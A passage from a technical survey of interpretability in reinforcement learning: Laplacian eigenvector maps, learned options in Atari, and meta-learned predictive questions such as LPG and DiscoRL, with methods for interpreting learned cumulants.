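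One-way moves also make the map hard to read, because they can give eigenvectors with complex entries. If an agent always goes clockwise around a ring of four states, one eigenvector is (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1, and this can't be drawn as a single map of heights. The usual remedy is to average the moves with their reversals, which gives real numbers but discards the direction. In the ring, the state just behind the agent is three steps away, but the averaged map places it next to the agent. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the reversal must account for how often the policy visits each state, which many formulas leave out. *SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses singular vectors, which are always real but come in pairs, with one pattern for the present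 and another for the future.

Giorgi and colleagues also studied how many eigenvectors a value function needs. They work with average reward instead of discounted reward, and prove that with the k smoothest exact eigenvectors the error is at most

‖r̄‖/√(μ₂μₖ₊₁)

where r̄ is the reward minus its long-run average, and μ₂ and μₖ₊₁ are Laplacian eigenvalues in order of size. A low μ₂ means that the world is poorly connected. It is 0.047 in the two-room world and would be about 0.095 without the wall. The bound therefore gets worse when there is a bottleneck, and their gridworld simulations supported the link between connectivity and error.

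A single door may cause less error than this suggests. If the walk is reversible, the error is also at most ‖r̄‖/μₖ₊₁, because only the discarded eigenvectors contribute to it. The second eigenvector separates the two sides of the door, so keeping it removes the main source of error. A building with many rooms has many small eigenvalues, so the approximation needs roughly one eigenvector per room.

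### Learning the right axes

A computer can find the eigenvectors of a small table directly. For larger worlds, *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) introduced a way to learn them from experience. A network gives each state several outputs, and training makes each output change as little as possible between successive states. To stop the outputs from all becoming constant or identical, training also pushes them to have a fixed size and to be uncorrelated.

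Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* that infinitely many other solutions score as well as the eigenvectors. In the corridor, the second and third eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, have roughness scores of 0.29 and 1. Mixing them equally gives two patterns that each score 0.65, so the total is the same. But one of the mixtures is (0.82, −0.16, −0.55, −0.11), which puts the right-hand end of the corridor between the first and second states. A network that learned these mixtures would have learned the correct space, but a person would find the axes very confusing.

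Wang and colleagues gave the outputs different weights in the objective, so that the true eigenvectors became the only optimal solution. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) shows that gradient descent can still settle on a mixture of them. It proposes the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), which makes each output uncorrelated with the ones before it but doesn't let later outputs change earlier ones. The first output therefore learns the smoothest pattern as if it were alone, the second learns the smoothest pattern uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The multipliers that enforce these constraints also give the eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues are different, the only stable solution is the true eigenvectors in the right order, though their signs are arbitrary.

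Gomez and colleagues tested ALLO on 12 grid worlds and measured how closely the learned patterns matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. When the network received the agent's coordinates, ALLO's average score was above 0.99 in 11 worlds. The older method scored as low as 0.30. ALLO scored 0.84 in the remaining world, a symmetric one with four rooms. Symmetry tends to produce equal eigenvalues, so some of the apparent error there may come from ALLO learning mixtures of the reference patterns that are just as valid.

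From pixels, ALLO scored above 0.99 in only six worlds, and 0.62 in the worst. In some of the failed runs, the network's output had collapsed to a constant. Gomez and colleagues had kept the settings from the earlier experiment, so better tuning might help. In their pictures of a large world with many rooms, the mixtures had more peaks and troughs than the true patterns, scattered irregularly.

### Values without learning successor features

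When a feature φᵢ is an eigenvector, its successor feature is simply φᵢ/(1 − γλᵢ), so the agent doesn't need to learn it. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues use this formula with eigenvectors over pairs of states and actions. Their agent learns only the reward weights w, and computes

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γλᵢ)

The test used a walled grid with 84 free squares, where the goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps. The two agents that used eigenvectors kept close to the maximum return after every switch. DQN and SimpleSF, the method of Chua and colleagues that learns features from pixels, lost most of their return each time. The eigenvector agents had an advantage, because one had received a complete map of the possible moves before it started and the other was told which square it was in.

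This agent computes every choice from the eigenvectors, so they accurately reflect how it chooses. A person can also read the resulting map of values, which fall smoothly with walking distance from the goal and change sharply across walls. It is harder to see why each square has the value it does, because the agent uses 128 eigenvectors, many of which vary quickly from square to square.

As in one-step FB, the values are for a policy the agent doesn't follow, here a random walk. In this grid, choosing the highest value at each step still gives a shortest path to either goal. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't. A mouse can reach cheese only through a narrow corridor lined with lava. A random walker would probably step into the lava, so the values in the corridor are negative and the mouse stays away, even though it could walk straight through. An observer might wrongly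 conclude that the mouse expects to fall in.

### Planning with distances on the map

*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) uses learned eigenvectors to measure distance, dividing each one by the square root of its Laplacian eigenvalue. The squared distance between two states on this rescaled map is then proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one to the other and back.

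In the four-state corridor, a round trip takes 8 steps on average between neighbours and 24 between the ends. The second eigenvector alone gives an estimate of 23.3 for the ends, but only 2 for the first two states. A few smooth eigenvectors can therefore approximate long distances well but short ones poorly.

Their planner, ALPS, groups nearby states on the map into regions, finds a route from region to region, and uses a learned model of the dynamics to choose actions. In a maze, the regions follow the passages instead of cutting through walls, so a person could read the plan as a list of places to visit. To test the map itself, Shehmar and colleagues compared a simplified version of ALPS with PcLast, a similar planner that uses a different learned map. With a single region, the planners had only distance on the map to guide them, and ALPS succeeded in 91% of attempts in a spiral maze,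 compared with 35% for PcLast.

The full planner did very well in the largest mazes but had trouble elsewhere. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column shows the best of six methods that don't plan. In the three maze tasks, the training data contained only short journeys.

| Task | ALPS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a giant maze | 92 | 2 |
| Humanoid robot in a giant maze | 62 | 3 |
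| Moving point in a maze with teleporters | 13 | 44 |
| Moving one cube | 68 | 68 |
| Moving two cubes | 2 | 40 |

A map that ignores direction can mislead the planner in mazes with teleporters. A teleporter may send the agent to another part of the maze or trap it in a place it can't escape. Because the map represents every move as reversible, it puts the entrances and exits close together, and the planner directs the agent toward a teleporter as if it were a safe shortcut. ALPS didn't lose in every maze of this kind, but Shehmar and colleagues found that it could never reach 100% in them.

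With two cubes, the map covers every combination of their positions. If the arm moves the first cube the same way twice, with the second cube in a different place each time, the two movements can appear in distant parts of the map. A person would describe both as "moving the first cube", but the map has no separate axis for that cube.

### What people recognised in Atari games

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained an agent called Wayfarer that learns eigenvectors from the screen while it plays. It turns the five smoothest non-constant eigenvectors into ten options, one to raise each eigenvector's value and one to lower it. Because the agent has both options, the arbitrary sign of each eigenvector doesn't matter. A separate network chooses between these options and ordinary joystick moves based on predicted game reward.

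In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of correct moves, Wayfarer's median score was 5,108. DreamerV3, which learns from imagined play, scored 2,524, and the older agent Rainbow scored 0. Wayfarer did much worse than DreamerV3 in Beam Rider, scoring 5,168 against 33,864. Across ten difficult games, the options multiplied the median score, measured relative to human players, by 2.5 and the mean by 1.2.

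Lintunen and Machado looked for groups of pixels that vary during play and strongly affect a pattern, to find out what the patterns respond to. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the smoothest pattern at first tracked the two slowest cars. This was correct, since their positions change slowly, but the player has no influence over them. Lintunen and Machado then also trained the network to infer the agent's action from two screens, which encourages the network to keep information about what the agent controls. After this change, the smoothest pattern tracked the player's height on the screen. A person can name both patterns, but only the second is useful as a skill.

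In Montezuma's Revenge, the sensitive pixels included keys, doors, skulls and laser gates. These often mark where the player can enter a new part of the game, like the door between the two rooms. However, the analysis pooled all the patterns, so it doesn't show that one pattern stands for keys and another for doors. Lintunen and Machado knew the game well and didn't test whether other people would recognise the same things.

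The options were easier to name, because people can watch what they do. In Montezuma's Revenge, one moved right and climbed down ladders, and another moved left along ropes. Each behaved the same way in rooms the agent had never visited. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues suggest in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) that people may find it easier to follow an agent's decisions as a sequence of meaningful skills, such as "reach the stairs", than as individual motor commands. They note that not all methods produce such skills.

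Even a good name for an option can overstate what the agent is about to do. In Private Eye, one option led the detective through streets and parks for almost two minutes of play, and by 6% of the way through training it reached a gun that the detective needs. Lintunen and Machado saw this by preventing the option from ending. In normal play, every option has a 20% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts five steps on average before the agent chooses again. An observer who says the agent is "going to fetch the gun" when it chooses this option is describing where the option leads if the agent keeps following it, which the agent may have no reason to do.

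## Can people interpret predictive questions that an agent has learned for itself?

People could name some of Wayfarer's options by watching what the agent did when it followed them. A prediction gives them less evidence of what it means, but if an engineer specified the GVF, they can look up its definition. Some agents learn the definition as well as the prediction, and keep whatever questions help them with their main task. The definition then consists of network weights, which a person has to interpret.

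### How an agent learns what to predict

Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, train two networks together. The question network takes the next few observations as input and outputs a set of cumulants and discounts. The agent has to wait for those observations, so it computes the cumulants a few steps late. The main network chooses actions and learns the answers, which are the discounted sums of those cumulants under its current policy. The answers are auxiliary tasks, which the agent learns only to improve the network layers it also uses for its main task.

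Training alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, the questions stay fixed while the agent improves its policy and its answers:

θ ← θ − η∇[L_main(θ) + L_answers(θ, κ)]

Here θ stands for the weights of the main network, κ for the weights of the question network and η for a step size. L_main is the loss for the main task and L_answers is the error in the answers. After ten such updates, which produce weights θ₁ to θ₁₀, the outer loop changes the questions, with its own step size β:

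κ ← κ − β∇[L_main(θ₁) + L_main(θ₂) + … + L_main(θ₁₀)]

The first gradient is with respect to θ and the second with respect to κ. The main loss doesn't contain κ. The questions affect that loss only through the weights that the agent learned while answering them, so the computer has to trace the second gradient back through all ten inner updates. Researchers call the second gradient a meta-gradient.

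Suppose, for example, that the shared part of the network is a single number θ, which starts at 0 and is also the agent's answer. The main task has a loss of ½(θ − 2)², so it goes best when θ = 2. The question's correct answer starts at κ = 1, and only errors in the agent's answer change θ. With η = 0.5, one inner update moves θ to 0.5, where the main loss is 1.125. Each unit increase in κ would have raised θ by half a unit, so the meta-gradient is (0.5 − 2) × 0.5 = −0.75, and an outer step with β = 1 raises κ to 1.75. If θ is reset to 0 and updated once before each outer step, κ ends up at 4. This is twice the number the main task needs, because the exaggerated target brings θ to 2 in a single update, so it would be wrong to read the 4 as a fact about the world.

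Neither update favors questions whose meaning people could name. If questions about parcels and rough ground are useful to the courier, many mixtures of the two will be just as useful. The questions also keep changing during training, because κ changes and because the cumulants depend on what the current policy observes, so a label that fits halfway through may not fit at the end.

Carvalho and colleagues also mention that meta-gradients don't guarantee that the reward is a weighted sum of the discovered cumulants. There may therefore be no reward weights to go with the predictions, which would make it harder to tell what the agent values.

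### Useful questions that nobody has named

Veeriah and colleagues first tested whether the discovered questions alone could train the shared layers. Only errors in the answers changed those layers, and the policy was a linear function of their output. The agents learned optimal policies in two small worlds, one of which required collecting two objects in the right order. Agents that answered random questions, or that predicted only the next reward, did notably worse. In six Atari games, agents trained on the discovered questions outperformed those trained on any of the hand-designed ones, which often learned almost nothing. In Gravitar and Frostbite they also outperformed IMPALA, a strong actor-critic agent that trained its layers directly on the main task, but direct training was generally faster. Each result is an average of only three runs.

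In normal use, both the main task and the questions train the shared layers. Veeriah and colleagues tested this setup on 57 Atari games, with 128 questions. They looked closely at the ten games where pixel control, a hand-designed task about changing parts of the image, had helped most. With the discovered questions, the agent did much better than IMPALA in six of these games, slightly better in two and worse in two.

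The study didn't examine what the 128 questions were about. Even a correct description of them would not explain a particular action, because the agent doesn't need the question network or the answers to choose one. An engineer could delete both after training without changing how the agent plays. The answers therefore aren't faithful explanations of its actions, though the questions influenced how it learned to represent the game.

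In *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021) built an agent whose choices depend on its answers to predictive questions. The agent tends a field in Monsoon World, where it earns a reward of 1 for watering during a drought or for not watering during a monsoon. It can't see the season, only the result of its last action. It computes its action values from the predictions of two GVFs, and a meta-gradient adjusts the GVFs' cumulants and policies to reduce the squared temporal-difference error of those values.

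Over 30 runs of a million steps each, an agent without GVFs did no better than chance. The agent was close to optimal with two expert-designed GVFs, which predicted how long it would be until watering had a given result, and it did about as well with two GVFs it had learned for itself.

These learned questions should be fairly easy to read. Each cumulant is a weighted sum of the observation's entries, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and each policy is a fixed set of action probabilities. A large weight on crop growth and a policy that nearly always waters would mean roughly "how much would grow if I kept watering?" Kearney and colleagues report how well the agent performed but not which questions it settled on, so we don't know whether the agent rediscovered the experts' questions or found others that worked. The questions would be harder to read if the observations were camera images, because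 the weights would apply to thousands of pixels.

Researchers still use the approach. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies it to agents that trade shares.

### Predictions with no cumulant at all

A discovered GVF is still the expected discounted sum of something. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) drops even that requirement. Its agent outputs a policy and a vector y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. A separate network, the learned policy gradient (LPG), reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, including its rewards and its values of y. LPG then outputs a signal for adjusting the policy and a target for y, and the agent updates both accordingly. An outer loop trains LPG across many agents in many small worlds to produce agents that earn a high return.

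At first, y has no meaning, and it acquires one only if LPG learns to use it. For example, LPG could learn to set the target for y to the reward plus the discounted y of the next state, which would make y a value function.

To see what y had come to represent, Oh and colleagues fixed a policy in a grid world, let LPG update only y, and mapped each of its 30 numbers across the grid. Some were high around the rewarding squares and spread to nearby squares, much as values do. They then trained a small network to recover the true values from y. At the agent's own discount factor, 0.995, the network did almost as well with y as with an ordinary learned value. It also recovered values from y at discount factors down to 0.9, which it could not do from the ordinary value. So y contains something like values at several horizons, although the researchers had not specified that it should.

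The maps are harder to read one at a time, because the 30 numbers add up to 1 and one can fall simply because another has risen. Oh and colleagues found that two random starting points for y converged to almost the same numbers, so the meaning was stable for a given rule. But the same LPG network updated both, and a second discovery run might produce a rule that uses y differently.

### A discovered rule that beat the human designs

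*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its method, DiscoRL, gives each agent two vectors of predictions without preset meaning. The vector y depends on the current state, and z depends on the state and an action. The agent also learns two predictions with fixed meanings, an ordinary action value and a prediction of its own next policy. As with LPG, a second network turns the agent's recent experience into targets for the policy and the discovered predictions, and a meta-gradient trains that network to increase the reward that agents collect.

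The first rule, Disco57, came from agents playing 57 Atari games. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 13.86, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This was higher than for any earlier rule. Disco57 also beat all published methods on the 16 ProcGen games, which were not used to discover it, and would have placed third in a 2021 contest at the difficult dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, came from 103 environments and did even better on most of the other tests.

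Oh and colleagues used several methods to study what Disco57's predictions contain. They plotted the predictions during play and found that some rose sharply shortly before a reward, or before a change in the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over actions. The courier's entropy is 0 if it always drives straight on, and 0.69 at a junction where it takes either road half the time. A prediction of future entropy is therefore about how undecided the agent itself will be, which few engineers would have thought to include as a cumulant.

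They also measured which parts of the screen most affected the predictions. These parts tended to be objects that might become important later, and differed from the parts that most affected the policy and the value.

Next, they trained networks to predict chosen quantities from the agent's outputs in ten Atari games. The discovered predictions contained more information about upcoming large rewards and future policy entropy than the policy or the value did. This result is consistent with the plots, but a longer vector can hold more information regardless of what it was trained to predict. A vector trained on random questions would be a useful comparison.

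Finally, Oh and colleagues tested how the rule uses the predictions. When they altered the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed strongly. The rule therefore builds targets from later predictions, as temporal-difference learning does, although nobody programmed it to. Performance fell substantially when they hid the predictions from the part of the rule that sets the predictions' own targets, and it fell further when they hid them from the whole rule, including the part that sets the policy's target.

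This is good evidence that the predictions guide learning. They would faithfully explain why the policy changed during training, but not why a trained agent moved left just now, because the agent picks the move from its policy output without using y or z. A person can understand the names "large rewards" and "future entropy", but they describe information that can be extracted from hundreds of numbers together, and Oh and colleagues didn't name each number.

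### What later work adds

The analysis covers Disco57, and a different discovered rule may use its predictions differently. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) studied the rule Disco103 by altering a memory that it carries from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling object, agents with the normal memory learned well when rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

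Disco103's prediction targets depend on the memory, so the same stretch of play can produce different targets early and late in an agent's life. This matters for interpretation, even though Luo didn't set out to name the predictions. An engineer who specifies a GVF can write down its definition, but a Disco103 prediction has only a rule whose output depends on the agent's learning history.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, placed Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. They report that the discovered predictions drifted until they were spread almost evenly over their 600 categories, which would leave little to interpret. The entropy they give is impossible for 600 categories in the units they state, so this finding needs checking. Still, predictions discovered in single-agent games could plausibly lose their meaning when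 another agent's learning keeps changing the environment.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on 16 games made of random neural networks. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with its untrained version in all 26 games tested, though a standard DQN agent still did better in most of them. Gaspard didn't analyse the agents' predictions, which would be harder to interpret in random games than in Atari games. In an Atari game, a person can compare a prediction with enemies, keys and lives. The state of a random game is 32 numbers that don't represent anything, so there are few named quantities to look for.

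### Four ways to interpret a learned cumulant

Suppose the courier has learned a cumulant that nobody defined, and that it equals 1 whenever the battery is charging and 0 otherwise. An engineer has a record of 1,000 steps, during which the courier visited the depot 30 times. On 10 of those visits it charged for ten steps each time, and on the other 20 it picked up a parcel, which took one step.

The quickest method is to plot the cumulant on a map. The map is bright at the depot and dark everywhere else, so the engineer knows where to look. But it averages over everything except position, including the battery level, so the engineer may label the cumulant "depot" and miss any effect of the battery. Oh and colleagues had an advantage in interpreting their maps of y, because they could draw the true values of the same squares next to each map.

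Regressing the cumulant on known quantities measures how closely each one matches it. In this record, being at the depot explains 81% of the variation in the cumulant, which looks like strong support for the wrong label. Charging would explain all of it, but the engineer would find this only by including charging in the regression. If the courier charged on every visit to the depot, the two labels would fit equally well. A flexible network, like those used for LPG and DiscoRL, may also extract information from an agent's predictions that the agent itself doesn't use.

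The engineer could instead collect the moments when the cumulant peaks and look for events that come before them. This needs no list of quantities and can turn up things as unexpected as the entropy of the policy. In the courier's record, every peak follows a drive through the depot gate, but only a third of those drives lead to a peak. The engineer will miss this by looking only at peaks. A low battery also comes before every peak and may occur at no other time, but it is the reason for charging, not what the cumulant measures.

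Finally, the engineer can remove the question, train the agent again and measure how much worse it performs. Of the four methods, only this one tests whether the question helps the agent perform the task. It doesn't reveal what the question is about, and a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the question was unimportant. If another cumulant also tracks the battery level, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the agent much worse. The result also depends on the task. Luo found that removing the auxiliary losses of Disco103 agents made little difference to Catch on an 8 × 8 grid but a large difference on a 16 × 16 grid. It also depends on when the questions are removed, since removing them from Veeriah and colleagues' agent after training would have no effect.

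An engineer can easily test the courier's "depot" label by moving the charger to another street. If the cumulant then responds to the charger's new location, as it does in this case, the label is wrong. With a discovered GVF, the engineer can also feed altered observations directly into the question network, without waiting for the agent to encounter them. LPG and DiscoRL have no separate cumulant to test. An engineer can alter the rule's inputs and see how the targets change, but the targets depend partly on the other predictions, which are also unlabeled.

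### Is it enough to test the effects?

One could argue that interpreting these questions matters little. If an agent performs well with a question and badly without it, an engineer can rely on the question without knowing what it means. Doctors have likewise prescribed drugs for years before anyone understood how they worked. The tests of DiscoRL show that evidence from performance can be strong, and relying on it is arguably safer than trusting a plausible but untested label.

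However, a test of effects covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try, and it can lead researchers to credit the wrong cause. When Luo reversed the actions in Catch, Disco103 agents seemed to recover far better than a DQN agent, but the DQN agent had been storing much more old experience. With equal storage, it did slightly better than the Disco103 agents. Luo and Li found something similar in a navigation task, where the return of a team with a Disco103 agent rose by 1.07 during training. The gain came from its partner's learning. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training.

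Naming what a cumulant tracks helps people anticipate problems in conditions that nobody has tried. An engineer who knows that a cumulant tracks charging can foresee trouble when the charger moves, but would have no reason to test that case if they knew only that the agent handles 10% fewer parcels without that cumulant. The reply is therefore more convincing for someone deciding whether to use an agent than for someone who wants to know what it expects, because knowing that a prediction matters doesn't tell them what is being predicted.

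### The price of named questions

An engineer can avoid the problem by allowing only questions that people have written. Whether this hurts performance seems to depend on whether anybody knows good questions. In Monsoon World, the experts' GVFs did as well as the learned ones. In Atari, Veeriah and colleagues' hand-designed questions did much worse than learned ones when the questions alone trained the shared layers.

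Oh and colleagues tested how much LPG benefits from learning what to predict by training a version that had an ordinary value function in place of y. This version still learned how to update the policy. In the small worlds used for discovery, it did much worse than full LPG and wasn't clearly better than A2C, a standard actor-critic method. Full LPG beat A2C in most of these worlds. It also trained agents that outscored humans in 14 Atari games, even though discovery hadn't used any Atari games, but A2C was better on Atari overall.

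The comparison probably overstates how much performance is lost by making predictions readable. The restricted version had one named prediction, while full LPG had 30 with no assigned meaning. A fairer comparison would have used 30 named predictions, including values at several discount factors, since y turned out to contain those. In Tug of War, Lin and colleagues' 17 named GVFs did better than 17 numbers with no assigned meaning.

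Letting an agent learn its own predictive questions can take a lot of computation. Discovering the Disco103 rule took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's AI processor cores. An engineer can use the finished rule without repeating that computation, but can't easily rerun the discovery to check whether the same predictions would emerge.

One compromise is to have the agent learn questions about individual objects. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) divides the image into slots, each meant to hold one object, and learns a cumulant from each slot. The agent's policy has the resulting predictions among its inputs, so they can affect its choices directly. If a slot reliably follows the same car, a person knows that the prediction is about that car, but still has to find out whether it concerns the car's speed, position or something else.

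Another possibility is to make the rule readable instead of the predictions. A person who saw that the target for y was r + γy′, where y′ is the next state's prediction, would recognise a value function at once. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tried to turn several learned rules into short formulas. This worked poorly for rules with many inputs or with a memory, and both LPG and DiscoRL have a memory. Language models were more promising, as they could write effective rules in code after relatively few attempts, provided they had a good rule to start from. The study used o3-mini, which newer models have long surpassed, so such rules may now be easier to find. Readable code would at least show how each prediction gets its target, even if working out what the prediction is about took more effort.
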